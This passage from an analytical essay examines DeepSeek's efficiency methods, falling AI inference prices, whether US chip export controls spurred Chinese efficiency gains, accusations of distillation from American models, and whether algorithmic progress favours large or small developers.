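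*DeepSeek-V4* reports that with one million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27% of the operations per token and 10% of the cache that V3.2 needs, while V4-Flash needs 10% and 7%. DeepSeek puts V4's cache at about 2% of what a common form of grouped-query attention would need.

These savings apply to extremely long texts, so they mostly benefit people who have a model read large collections of documents or work on a long task. V4-Pro probably needs more arithmetic than V3.2 to answer a short question, because it uses 49 billion parameters per token and V3.2 uses 37 billion.

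DeepSeek went further in September with a new model, described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). Its main cache uses 890 bytes per token, about a quarter as much as V4-Flash's and 1/437 as much as that of DeepSeek's first model. Several layers share the same cache entries, and most of the numbers in them are stored in only 4 bits. DeepSeek reports that the 4-bit cache made the model only marginally worse.

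The model also does less work on prompts. It has 40 layers, and the upper 20 calculate their main cache entries from the output of the twentieth layer, so the model can skip most of the work in the upper half for most prompt tokens. It uses 8 billion parameters per token when reading and 16 billion when writing. DeepSeek chose this design because AI agents read much more than they write, as they take in web pages, program code and the results of their own actions.

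V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters, nearly twice as many as V4-Flash, and performs better overall in DeepSeek's tests. Before post-training, it roughly matched V4-Pro in knowledge, reasoning and programming while using about a quarter as many parameters per token. DeepSeek acknowledges that V4.1-Flash still trails much larger models on scientific tasks that require expert knowledge.

### Fetching fewer bytes

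Storing parameters with 4 bits instead of 8 halves the data that chips have to fetch. Four bits can represent only 16 different values, so small groups of parameters again need their own scales. At 4 bits, V3 would take up about 340 gigabytes. It would fit on eight H100s and leave roughly 300 gigabytes of their memory free, enough for the latent caches of about 400 conversations of 10,000 tokens each.

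V4's 4-bit expert parameters speed up decoding if the chips would otherwise spend most of their time fetching parameters. They don't speed up the arithmetic on current chips, but DeepSeek expects that future chips could do the multiplication about a third more efficiently. Developers can also round a finished model to 4 bits, which is simpler but gives the model no chance to adapt to the rounding.

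A provider can also get more than one token each time the chips fetch the model's parameters. V3 has a component that predicts an additional token, and the full model can check that prediction while producing its own next token. If the prediction is right, one fetch yields two tokens. The software discards wrong predictions, so they don't lower the quality of the answer.

### Separate machines for reading and writing

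DeepSeek runs prefill and decoding on separate groups of chips. Prefill needs fast arithmetic, while decoding needs fast memory. If the same chips did both, one user's long prompt could also delay other users' next words. For V3, the smallest prefill group had 32 H800s and the smallest decoding group had 320. Each chip in the decoding group held only one expert per layer, so it had few parameters to fetch. Of the 320 chips, 64 held the shared expert and extra copies of the busiest routed experts.

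This arrangement lets a provider use the chips best suited to each step. A Chinese company could process prompts on its strongest chips and write the replies on H20s, which have fast memory but slow processing.

Batching can make replies cheaper to serve, but slow connections between chips still limit how quickly one user gets an answer. Zhao and colleagues calculated a theoretical maximum for V3 of about 67 tokens per second on servers joined by a network that carries 50 gigabytes per second. The maximum was about 1,200 on Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a system of 72 chips with connections 18 times as fast. At these speeds, a reply with 10,000 tokens of reasoning would take about two and a half minutes on the slower system and eight seconds on the faster one.

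### How fast prices are falling

Technical savings should eventually lower prices, but prices also depend on profit margins, and a company may sell at a loss to attract customers. Price and compute are therefore only loosely connected. For example, Moonshot's K3 cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens at its release and was not sold as a discount model, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). K3 uses 2.8 times as many parameters per token as R1, but its output cost almost seven times as much as R1's had. Moonshot was short of chips, and a high price is one way to limit demand.

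In the best-known estimates, from 2025, Epoch AI found that the price of a fixed capability was falling 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of doctoral-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. These figures compare prices per token, so they don't account for the many extra tokens that reasoning models use. Epoch AI later said they were not ideal evidence, partly because developers may have tuned their models to the benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates very roughly that the price falls 5- to 10-fold a year.

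Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found the same range in *The Price of Progress*, a study of prices from April 2024 to November 2025. To calculate the cost of running each model on a benchmark, they multiplied the number of tokens it used by the lowest price any provider charged. They then estimated how the cost of a given score changed over time, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. On a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

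One study used open-weight models to separate technical progress from changes in profit margins. Any company can offer these models to customers, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. After also removing the effect of falling hardware prices, the study attributed about a threefold price reduction a year to better algorithms. In one range of scores, the price of closed models dropped suddenly while that of open models did not, which suggests that competition had cut margins on closed models.

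The threefold figure is the best available estimate of the technical saving, but it includes gains from better training data and distillation, which let a small model match an older, larger one, as well as gains from better serving methods. The estimate would also be too high if companies increasingly sold access to open-weight models below cost.

List prices have fallen more slowly. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that the price per token halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones, or falls of about 47% and 36% a year. These rates do not hold capability fixed, because a customer who buys an economy model every year gets a better model each time as well as a lower price.

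### Price per token and price per task

The price of a finished task depends on the number of tokens as well as the price per token. At $10 per million tokens, a 1,000-token answer costs one cent. If a reasoning model writes 20,000 tokens to answer the same question, the answer costs four cents, even at $2 per million.

A newer model can also cost less to use even when each token costs more, if it needs far fewer tokens. Epoch AI gives an example from FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of them. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. The total cost fell by about two-thirds, even though each token was nearly three times as expensive.

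The number of input tokens is especially important for agents. Suppose an agent using K3 takes 50 steps and each step adds 4,000 tokens to its input. If the provider processed the whole input again at every step, the agent would use 5.1 million input tokens, costing $15.30. If the provider kept the cache between steps, it would process only the 200,000 new tokens, costing $0.60 plus any charge for using the cache. DeepSeek's caches are smaller, so they are cheaper to keep on ordinary storage drives between steps.

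The most capable models have nevertheless become more expensive to use. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned at greater length. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task on one test of its o3 model. On the graduate-level science questions, about half of the improvement was associated with higher spending, so a customer with a fixed budget would have seen only about half as much progress.

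## Did the shortage cause the efficiency gains?

DeepSeek designed some of V3's methods around the H800's slow connections, which is the most direct evidence that US export controls influenced Chinese research. Engineers with faster connections would have had less reason to write DualPipe or to limit each token to experts on four servers.

Other savings in V3 are less closely tied to the H800's limits. Latent attention and 8-bit numbers both save memory, and 8-bit numbers also speed up arithmetic, but the H800 had as much memory as the H100 and calculated just as fast. If the controls led to these methods, it was by leaving DeepSeek with too few chips overall, which a lack of money can also do.

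In 2026 Azeem Azhar and Hannah Petrovic, of the newsletter Exponential View, spent a week visiting 14 Chinese AI and robotics organisations, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, ByteDance and Alibaba. Every laboratory told them that it was short of compute and therefore ran fewer experiments and built smaller models. Several adopt a change only if it improves efficiency by at least 20%, according to Huxiu's *中国AI，或许正在重演丰田逆袭底特律的剧本* (2026), a Chinese translation of the pair's article. Azhar and Petrovic compare these laboratories to Toyota, which developed its production system when steel and capital were scarce and later overtook Detroit's carmakers.

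Brendan Burke of the research firm Futurum also credits the shortage. He says in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) that Chinese laboratories found more efficient forms of attention "because they had less compute to work with", while US laboratories at first just used more compute.

These statements are good evidence that Chinese engineers feel short of compute, but weaker evidence about what they would have done with more. The companies also want to impress foreign visitors. A British participant in a tour of the labs says in Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* that the visitors played a part in their hosts' international marketing, though he considers the efficiency breakthroughs genuine.

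### The four-to-seven-times estimate

Azhar and Petrovic estimate that Chinese laboratories get four to seven times as much capability from each unit of compute as scaling laws predict. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that predicts a model's performance from its size and the amount of training data. Their argument has four steps:

1. The United States had about three times as much AI compute as China in 2023 and nearly eight times as much by early 2026. At the end of 2025, China had roughly as much as the US had two years earlier.
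2. If Chinese companies use half of their compute to serve customers, they have about as much left for training as US laboratories had in mid-2023.
3. With the same methods, Chinese models should therefore be at least two years behind.
4. The actual gap is three to six months according to DeepSeek, or eight months according to CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre.

They attribute the difference to efficiency. They don't show how they converted months into a factor of four to seven, but a simple formula gives the same range:

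efficiency factor = *g*<sup>(expected lag − actual lag)</sup>,

where *g* is the yearly growth of US training compute and the lags are in years. If *g* is 2.9 and the actual lag is eight months, an expected lag of 24 months gives a factor of 4.1, and an expected lag of 30 months gives 7.0.

If this reconstruction is right, the estimate compares current Chinese methods with US methods from eight months earlier, because that is when US laboratories had models of the same quality. US methods have improved since then. At the rate Lin and Heim gave in the RAND commentary, they became twice as efficient in those eight months, which would halve the Chinese advantage.

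The result also depends heavily on the size of the gap. In July 2026, according to Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, minutes of a DeepSeek investor meeting put the company 12 to 18 months behind the leading US laboratories. DeepSeek had not confirmed the minutes were authentic. The table applies the same formula to a gap in the middle of that range.

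| Actual lag of Chinese models | Efficiency factor | Factor after allowing for US progress |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 4.1–7.0 | 2.1–3.5 |
| 15 months | 2.2–3.8 | 0.6–1.0 |

With a 15-month lag, Chinese methods would be no better than American ones, and perhaps worse.

The compute figures are also uncertain. Azhar and Petrovic call the amount left for training a rough guess. If smuggled chips gave Chinese laboratories twice as much training compute as Azhar and Petrovic assumed, the factor would again fall by half. But more companies share the compute in China than in the US, so each has less for its own models than one would infer from the national total, and the true factor could be higher.

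The estimate also counts as efficiency everything that compute cannot explain, including any capability Chinese developers copied from American models and any gain from tuning a model to do well on benchmarks. Even a real efficiency advantage could have causes other than the shortage.

Azhar and Petrovic also point to prices. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, cost 11 times as much per input token as DeepSeek's V4-Pro and 28 times as much per output token. The Chinese developer Z.ai claims a gross margin of about 50%, which suggests that Chinese companies are not all selling below cost. But Anthropic's price includes its own profit, so the price ratio is weak evidence of how much more compute its model uses.

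### Where the ideas came from

Well-supplied companies developed several of V3's central ideas before the controls began in October 2022. Mixture of experts dates to a 1991 paper by Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), by Noam Shazeer and colleagues, mostly at Google, applied it to language models with up to 137 billion parameters. By 2021 Google had trained a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters, more than twice as many as V3.

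In 2019 Shazeer also proposed multi-query attention, which shrinks the KV cache by having all the heads share one set of keys and values. Google researchers' grouped-query attention of 2023 and DeepSeek's latent attention of 2024 shrink the cache in other ways.

Low-precision training has a similar history. Researchers at Baidu and Nvidia showed in 2017 how to train models largely with 16-bit numbers, and an IBM team trained smaller networks with 8-bit numbers in 2018. In 2022 Nvidia, Arm and Intel proposed 8-bit formats and tested them on language models with up to 175 billion parameters. Nvidia's H100, announced earlier that year, already supported 8-bit arithmetic, so DeepSeek's H800s did too.

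| Idea | Earlier work | What DeepSeek added |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Google, 2017–2021 | Many small experts alongside a shared one, and an adjustable bias to balance their load |
| Shared keys and values | Google, 2019 and 2023 | Compression of all heads' keys and values into one short list |
| Low-precision training | Baidu and Nvidia, 2017; IBM, 2018; Nvidia, Arm and Intel, 2022 | Separate scales for small groups of numbers, used in a model with 671 billion parameters |

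Google had more chips than almost anyone, but it served so many users that a small saving on each request was worth a lot. Ordinary commercial pressure was enough to produce the basic ideas. DeepSeek added substantially to them, and the shortage may have led its engineers to develop and combine the ideas sooner than they otherwise would have.

### DeepSeek before the controls

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used machine learning to trade. Trading firms care about fast software and have the money to hire people who can write it. High-Flyer was one of several Chinese companies that stockpiled tens of thousands of A100 chips before the controls, according to the World Economic Forum (2025).

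The fund was already saving money on the connections between chips when it could still buy the best chips. In 2021 it began building a cluster called Fire-Flyer 2 with about 10,000 A100s, using a cheaper version of the chip with slower connections than those in Nvidia's standard servers. Its engineers wrote their own communication software to make up for the slower connections. In *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024), they reported performance close to that of Nvidia's servers at half the cost.

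This weakens the argument from the H800. DeepSeek's engineers had worked around slow connections before US export controls forced them to, which suggests they would have pursued some of the same savings without the controls. But High-Flyer had chosen the cheaper chips for its own purposes, and a company that wanted to train a model as large as V3 might have bought faster connections if it could.

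Many Chinese companies also had better chips than the controls were meant to allow. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) found from Tencent's research and public code that the company had used A100s, though it had also trained advanced models on the weaker H20 with the help of better software. In 2026, Chinese companies still relied largely on Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips to train leading models, and used them through partners abroad, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). Large Chinese technology firms were also increasingly buying banned B300s directly, according to a Chinese media report summarised in ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026).

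A company that can still get chips is less constrained than the export rules suggest, but smuggled chips and chips rented abroad can cost more and may suddenly become unavailable. Hicks's argument is about prices, so expensive compute would encourage Chinese companies to economize on it even if they could always find some.

Limited funding and price competition could push Chinese developers to be efficient even without export controls. Azhar and Petrovic report that Chinese AI start-ups raised $12.4 billion in 2025, compared with $285 billion in the United States. In written testimony to a US congressional committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan attributed the start-ups' lack of compute to both the controls and limited capital. War on the Rocks describes price wars so fierce that Chinese commentators call them *neijuan*, or "involution". A developer in a price war wants to cut the cost of serving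 each user even if it has plenty of chips.

Competition and openness also help explain how fast the savings spread. Moonshot, Z.ai and Ant Group all adopted latent attention after DeepSeek published it in May 2024. Because the method was already public, they did not need a shortage to push them to invent it, though a shortage may have made them more eager to use it.

### Learning from the leaders

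A developer who follows others can skip many of their failed experiments. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners ran soon after the first runner showed it was possible. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure system, within seven months. Several laboratories built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, some with several times less training compute. R1's low cost is therefore partly due to when it was developed. A US laboratory that started at the same time could also have saved compute by following o1.

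In distillation, the follower also learns from the leader's answers. A model that learns to reason by itself must attempt each problem many times, and most attempts are useless at first. Training on a stronger model's worked solutions avoids much of this work, which the stronger model's developer has already done.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all reported such campaigns against their models in February 2026. Anthropic said Chinese laboratories had used 24,000 fraudulent accounts for 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to Lawfare. Google described an attack of 100,000 queries. In April the White House made a similar accusation. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said distillation let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*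 (2026). He also said these models lacked the full capabilities of the originals, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

On 8 September, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies say the Chinese government was probably aware. The companies allegedly used resellers called "transfer stations" to get round regional bans, and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers to save money. The agencies also say that distillation is the core of the companies' development strategy, and that DeepSeek's $5.6 million cost figure is misleading because it leaves out the cost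 of the distilled data.

China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless" and credited the country's AI progress to technological self-reliance, as Osmonbekov reported.

Some of the advisory's details about DeepSeek cannot be right as written. It lists 12 American models as ones DeepSeek distilled to train V3 and R1, but at least eight of them came out after R1, including GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. DeepSeek may have used those eight or more for later versions of V3 and R1, but it could not have used them for the versions that surprised investors in January 2025.

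The original R1 is also difficult to explain as a copy of o1, because OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users. DeepSeek's researchers told reviewers for the journal *Nature* in 2025 that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the web pages used to train V3 contained some AI-generated text.

The timing makes the case against Moonshot more plausible. The agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Moonshot released K3 in July, so Moonshot could have used that data only late in K3's development.

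Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much capability Chinese models owe to distillation. Distillation uses little text compared with pretraining. If Anthropic's 16 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens each, they would contain 32 billion tokens, about 0.2% of V3's training text. But a small amount of good data can teach a model a lot in post-training. DeepSeek used only about 800,000 examples to train the smaller models it distilled from R1, the best of which performed about as well as o1-mini.

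People with inside knowledge also disagree. In November 2026 an unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor among several. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that distillation and theft are unlikely to explain most of China's progress, because researchers in China publish more than 40% of the world's AI papers. That figure shows that China has many researchers, but not how its companies trained particular models.

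Distillation cannot explain most of the engineering savings, because a chatbot's answers don't reveal how to compress a KV cache or keep chips busy while data travels. DeepSeek published its models' weights, so outsiders can check the models' design and measure how much memory they use. Distillation better explains why a Chinese model scores well for its training compute than why it is cheap to run.

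Distillation may also be a response to the shortage, since a company that lacks the compute to generate millions of its own attempts at a problem has more reason to collect answers from another company's model. But distillation depends on other companies building stronger models first, and it could become harder as American companies block suspicious accounts. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, lists a crackdown on distillation among the pressures that could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. If the gap widened after a successful crackdown while Chinese companies kept the same compute, that would help show how much distillation had contributed.

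### ByteDance and Liang Wenfeng

ByteDance's AI division has about ten times as much compute as DeepSeek, yet DeepSeek is better known for efficiency and has published the more influential methods for saving compute. At first this seems to support the scarcity argument, because both companies are Chinese, hire from the same universities and face the same export controls.

However, ByteDance also works hard on efficiency. *Comet* (2025) describes ByteDance software that overlaps communication and calculation in mixture-of-experts models, much as DeepSeek's does. It made these models run about 1.7 times as fast on average, and ByteDance saved millions of chip-hours by using it on clusters of around 10,000 chips. A large company gains more in total from such software because it can use it on more chips.

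ByteDance is also less open about its methods, and Azhar and Petrovic describe it as the main exception to the Chinese habit of sharing them. DeepSeek may therefore seem more inventive partly because outsiders can read about more of its inventions. A fair comparison would include the methods that ByteDance, OpenAI and others keep secret.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, describes scarcity as a disadvantage. According to the July minutes, he said "the biggest gap between us and the US lies in resources." He attributed all the differences in talent, models and applications to differences in computing power. He said the largest models in the world used roughly 800 billion parameters for each token, about ten times as many as China's best. DeepSeek had raised $7.4 billion in its first outside funding round, but he said the company could not train a model that large even if it spent all the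 money on compute.

Liang was trying to raise money, which gave him a reason to stress how much compute DeepSeek needed. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, reported that the company suspended its second funding round days after comments widely attributed to him spread online. If the minutes are accurate, he also modified his earlier claim that money was never the problem, because he now named both the purchase restrictions and lower Chinese investment as problems.

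His remarks are consistent with the idea that scarcity improved DeepSeek's methods, since better technology can accompany lower output, as in Acemoglu's example of scarce labour. According to the minutes, DeepSeek had about a twentieth of the compute of leading US companies and achieved comparable results. His remarks are much harder to reconcile with the stronger claim in the early Brookings commentary that the controls may be speeding up China's progress overall.

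DeepSeek's chip supply has since improved. According to the minutes, it had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous two months. In September it released V4.1-Flash, whose main cache is about a quarter the size of V4-Flash's. DeepSeek evidently remained interested in efficiency after getting more chips, although its engineers had probably begun the work before the chips arrived.

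### Why poorly supplied start-ups don't lead

Lin and Heim object that if scarcity produced better innovation, poorly equipped start-ups should lead the field. This is a convincing argument against the claim that scarcity alone produces better innovation, but it does not refute the narrower claim that scarcity helps a laboratory with skilled researchers and enough compute to test their ideas. DeepSeek had both, with its 10,000 A100s and a large pool of Chinese engineers to hire from. Popp's study of energy patents also supports the narrower claim.

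Leading the field is also a poor measure of efficiency, because a start-up can invent a better method and still lack the chips to build the best model. Small developers outside China have made important contributions. The French start-up Mistral released Mixtral, an influential open-weight mixture-of-experts model, in December 2023, a year before V3. Keller Jordan, an American researcher, developed the Muon optimiser while competing to train a small language model as quickly as possible on eight H100s. Neither was under US export controls, so limited resources may encourage efficiency regardless of why they are limited.

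The more limited claim is harder to test. If a laboratory short of compute finds nothing, supporters of the claim can say it had too little, and if it succeeds, they can credit the right amount of scarcity. To make a testable prediction, they would have to say beforehand how much compute is enough.

### What statistical studies have found

Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, looked for changes in Chinese AI research after US policy announcements. They counted papers posted on a large research website from 2022 to 2025 whose titles or abstracts linked efficiency methods to limits such as memory or training cost. There were six topics, including compression, efficient training and running models on small devices. For each topic, they calculated

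(China<sub>*q*</sub> − US<sub>*q*</sub>) − (China<sub>2022Q3</sub> − US<sub>2022Q3</sub>),

where each term is the number of author contributions in a quarter *q* or in the third quarter of 2022, just before the first controls. Chinese output in these topics rose relative to American output.

Jin and colleagues interpret this as a shift in China's research emphasis, but they counted efficiency papers rather than measuring them as a share of all AI papers. Suppose China produced 100 efficiency papers in the first period and the US produced 80. If China's AI research then tripled across all topics and America's doubled, China would have 300 efficiency papers and the US 160. The gap would grow from 20 to 140 even if neither country had shifted its emphasis toward efficiency. The data also cover less than a year before the controls, which is too short to show whether Chinese research was already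 growing faster.

They also compared how often programmers made copies of GitHub projects, called forks, before and after four US policy events, including three rounds of export controls. After the events, projects related to language models gained an average of 0.143 extra forks a week from China and 0.012 from the US. Forks measure interest in open AI software, which may have nothing to do with efficiency.

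The study also identified countries by the time of day, counting forks made before 18:00 as Chinese and later ones as American. GitHub records events in Universal Time, so the "Chinese" hours also include the European working day and the American morning. One of the five-week periods began on 2 December 2024 and included the release of V3, which could have increased forks for reasons unrelated to the controls.

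Studies of other industries don't settle the question either. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a study of 30 semiconductor companies that found no evidence that export controls had hindered innovation. Affected companies spent more on research and filed more patents. But other research has found that Chinese firms produced fewer and lower-quality patents after Washington placed them on its trade blacklist. Chip designers may also respond differently from AI laboratories, because controls on foreign chips give the designers new customers but make the laboratories' research more expensive.

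A clean test would measure how much compute each laboratory's methods need, instead of counting papers or patents. Researchers could train models with each laboratory's methods on the same data, to remove the effect of distillation, and compare the compute-equivalent gains. They would then compare how fast these gains grew before and after a change in chip supply, both at laboratories that lost compute and at similar ones that did not.

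The November 2026 rule on remote access may provide such a change. From mid-February 2027, some Chinese laboratories could lose the chips they rent abroad, while others that rely on chips in China will be much less affected. If shortages lead to better methods, the first group should improve its efficiency faster. But to test this, researchers would need laboratories to disclose methods they now keep secret, and would have to account for the second group copying the first group's published work. The test would also take years. In Hanlon's study of the cotton shortage, patents for the more advanced machines peaked only in the third year.

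## Do efficiency gains help those with little compute catch up, or those with the most pull ahead?

DeepSeek published its methods, so its richer rivals can use them too. The access effect makes a given result cheaper for a small developer, while the performance effect lets a large one build a better model on the same budget. Whether the small developer narrows the gap depends on how its savings from a new method compare with the large developer's, and on how much a better model is worth.

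### One capability and three budgets

In 2020, training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in rented compute. Two years later the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of that, according to Pilz and colleagues. Suppose the cost of some new capability also falls tenfold every two years, starting from $1 billion. Three developers have fixed budgets for a training run: a laboratory with $100 million, a start-up with $10 million and a university with $1 million. The table divides each budget by the cost of the capability, so a developer can train a model with that capability once the developer's figure reaches 1.

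| Year | Cost of the capability | Laboratory | Start-up | University |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 2 | $100 million | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 4 | $10 million | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 6 | $1 million | 100 | 10 | 1 |

The laboratory reaches the capability after two years, the start-up after four and the university after six. By then the laboratory's budget covers a hundred times the compute that the capability requires, and the laboratory has probably moved on to something better. Its figure is a hundred times the university's in every row, because shared progress doesn't change the ratio between budgets. If one developer has *r* times the budget of another and costs fall by a factor of *g* each year, the poorer one reaches the same capability ln(*r*)/ln(*g*) years later.

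In practice the leaders' budgets also grow. The cost of training frontier models rises about 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. If the laboratory's budget grew that fast and the university's stayed the same, the ratio of the two would rise from 100 to more than 1,200 in two years. Leaders may also keep some of their methods secret. But if a leader publishes its weights, others don't have to pay to train the model, and the university could have the capability in year two.

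A hundredfold advantage in compute does not always help much. Pilz and colleagues give the example of software that reads handwritten digits, which has been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s. More compute can hardly improve it, so small developers have caught up. In trading or litigation, by contrast, having a slightly better model may bring most of the rewards.

### Methods that save more at larger scale

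The table assumes that a better method saves every developer the same percentage. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. A 2024 study led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI had estimated that training methods for language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, but nobody had shown which methods produced the gain.

Gundlach and colleagues first removed or replaced one component of a small transformer at a time and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same prediction error. Most components saved less than half of the compute. Multiplying the individual savings gave a 21.7-fold gain over the LSTM, the older design that transformers replaced. But when they changed all the components together, the gain was only 7.9-fold, because the improvements partly overlap. They then multiplied this by published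 estimates for methods they had not tested: about 2-fold for mixture of experts, up to 3-fold for better data and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The total was about 76-fold, hundreds of times less than 22,000.

One group of researchers argues that some methods save far more compute in large training runs than in small ones. They trained transformers and LSTMs of several sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level.

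This happens when the two designs improve at different rates as compute grows. Suppose the avoidable part of the prediction error is *aC*<sup>−α</sup> for the LSTM and *bC*<sup>−β</sup> for the transformer, where *C* is compute and β is larger than α. At equal error, the transformer's saving grows in proportion to *C*<sup>1−α/β</sup>, where *C* is the compute the LSTM would need. If α were two-thirds of β, a thousandfold increase in *C* would make the saving ten times as large.

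Gundlach and colleagues extended the measured curves to 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, their figure for notable models in 2023. At that scale they could account for a 3,360-fold gain:

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Grows with compute? |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 | Yes |
| Better balance between parameters and text | 3.7 | Yes |
| Everything else they included | 2.6 | No |

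The two changes that depend on scale make up 88% of the total in logarithmic terms, since ln(352 × 3.7) is 88% of ln(3,360).

The second of these changes corrected a mistake. In 2020 OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan advised developers to use most of any extra compute to add parameters and relatively little to train on more text. Two years later DeepMind's Chinchilla team found that parameters and text should grow at the same rate. Kaplan's advice wasted little compute on small models but more and more as models grew. It was wrong partly because his team had relied on small experiments. Laboratories without enough compute for large experiments run the same risk.

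For someone training a model with 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold in a decade. Hardware improved more, about 32-fold, if its performance doubled every two years. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that better algorithms have helped large developers much more than small ones.

But small here means very little compute, since an H100 can perform 10<sup>16</sup> operations in about ten seconds. DeepSeek trained V3 with about 250 times as much compute as Gundlach and colleagues assume for a notable model in 2023, so it got the full benefit of both changes. A switch to a steeper curve also widens the gap between two developers only once. With the invented exponents above, a tenfold lead in compute would have become the equivalent of a 32-fold lead in LSTM compute when both developers adopted transformers. After that, they would have been on the same curve again.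 The finding therefore applies more to universities and hobbyists than to the leading Chinese laboratories, unless future methods also have steeper curves.

The measured yearly rate of progress also depends on which model is used for comparison. If developers trained ever larger transformers with a mixture of experts but invented nothing new, the models' efficiency would appear to grow by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM, because the models are getting bigger, but it wouldn't grow at all compared with an ordinary transformer.

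The experiments support scale dependence better than the exact figures. The LSTM runs used less than 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP, so the result depends on extrapolating by about five orders of magnitude, as Ho points out in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). The two large changes still account for most of the gain if the difference between the exponents is 25% larger or smaller than measured. But researchers have spent much less effort on scaling up LSTMs than transformers, and better settings might narrow the difference. Gundlach and colleagues did not run experiments on data, and their analysis stops in 2023, before reasoning models. They also leave a 6.5-fold gap between their total and the earlier estimate.

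*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) provides similar evidence. It compared the training compute of 809 models released from October 2022 to March 2025 with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Compute explained 80 to 90% of the performance of the best models. This result partly relies on an estimate, because OpenAI has not disclosed how much compute it used for GPT-4.5, the best model in the sample.

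Below the frontier, methods mattered much more. Among large developers, the compute needed to score 15% (after adjusting for lucky guesses) fell 50-fold, and with small developers included it fell nearly 8,000-fold. Mertens and colleagues also estimated how efficiently each company uses compute. DeepSeek was only 2.3 times as efficient as small developers, while Microsoft was 60 times as efficient. Microsoft's figure probably reflects its small Phi models, which learned partly from text written by larger models. If so, it shows how little compute a developer needs to copy an existing capability rather than create a new one.

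### Progress from better data

Better training text may have contributed more than Gundlach and colleagues assumed. For their article *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han chose one published recipe for building a model and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models with different combinations of the two and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, while the same change of recipe cut it 3.7-fold.

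The older collection contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newer one draws on the whole web, and its makers trained a separate model to pick out the pages most likely to improve performance.

Multiplying the savings from data and model design gives a 44-fold gain, but Patel and Han measured a combined gain of 1.57-fold a year, which compounds to only about 15-fold over six years. The two savings therefore seem to overlap, much as Gundlach and colleagues found for components of the model, although Patel and Han describe the two savings as mostly independent.

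This kind of progress should help small developers at least as much as large ones. Anyone can download the collections, and Patel and Han suggest that careful selection matters most for small models, which have little capacity to waste on bad text. A very large model can learn from almost any useful text, and needs so much of it that strict filtering would leave too little.

Patel and Han's largest training runs used 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, about three hours on one H100 at full speed, so these runs may not show the main value of new model designs. Patel and Han argue that the designs mattered less for saving compute than for making very large training runs possible, because many of them prevent failures that only occur in large models.

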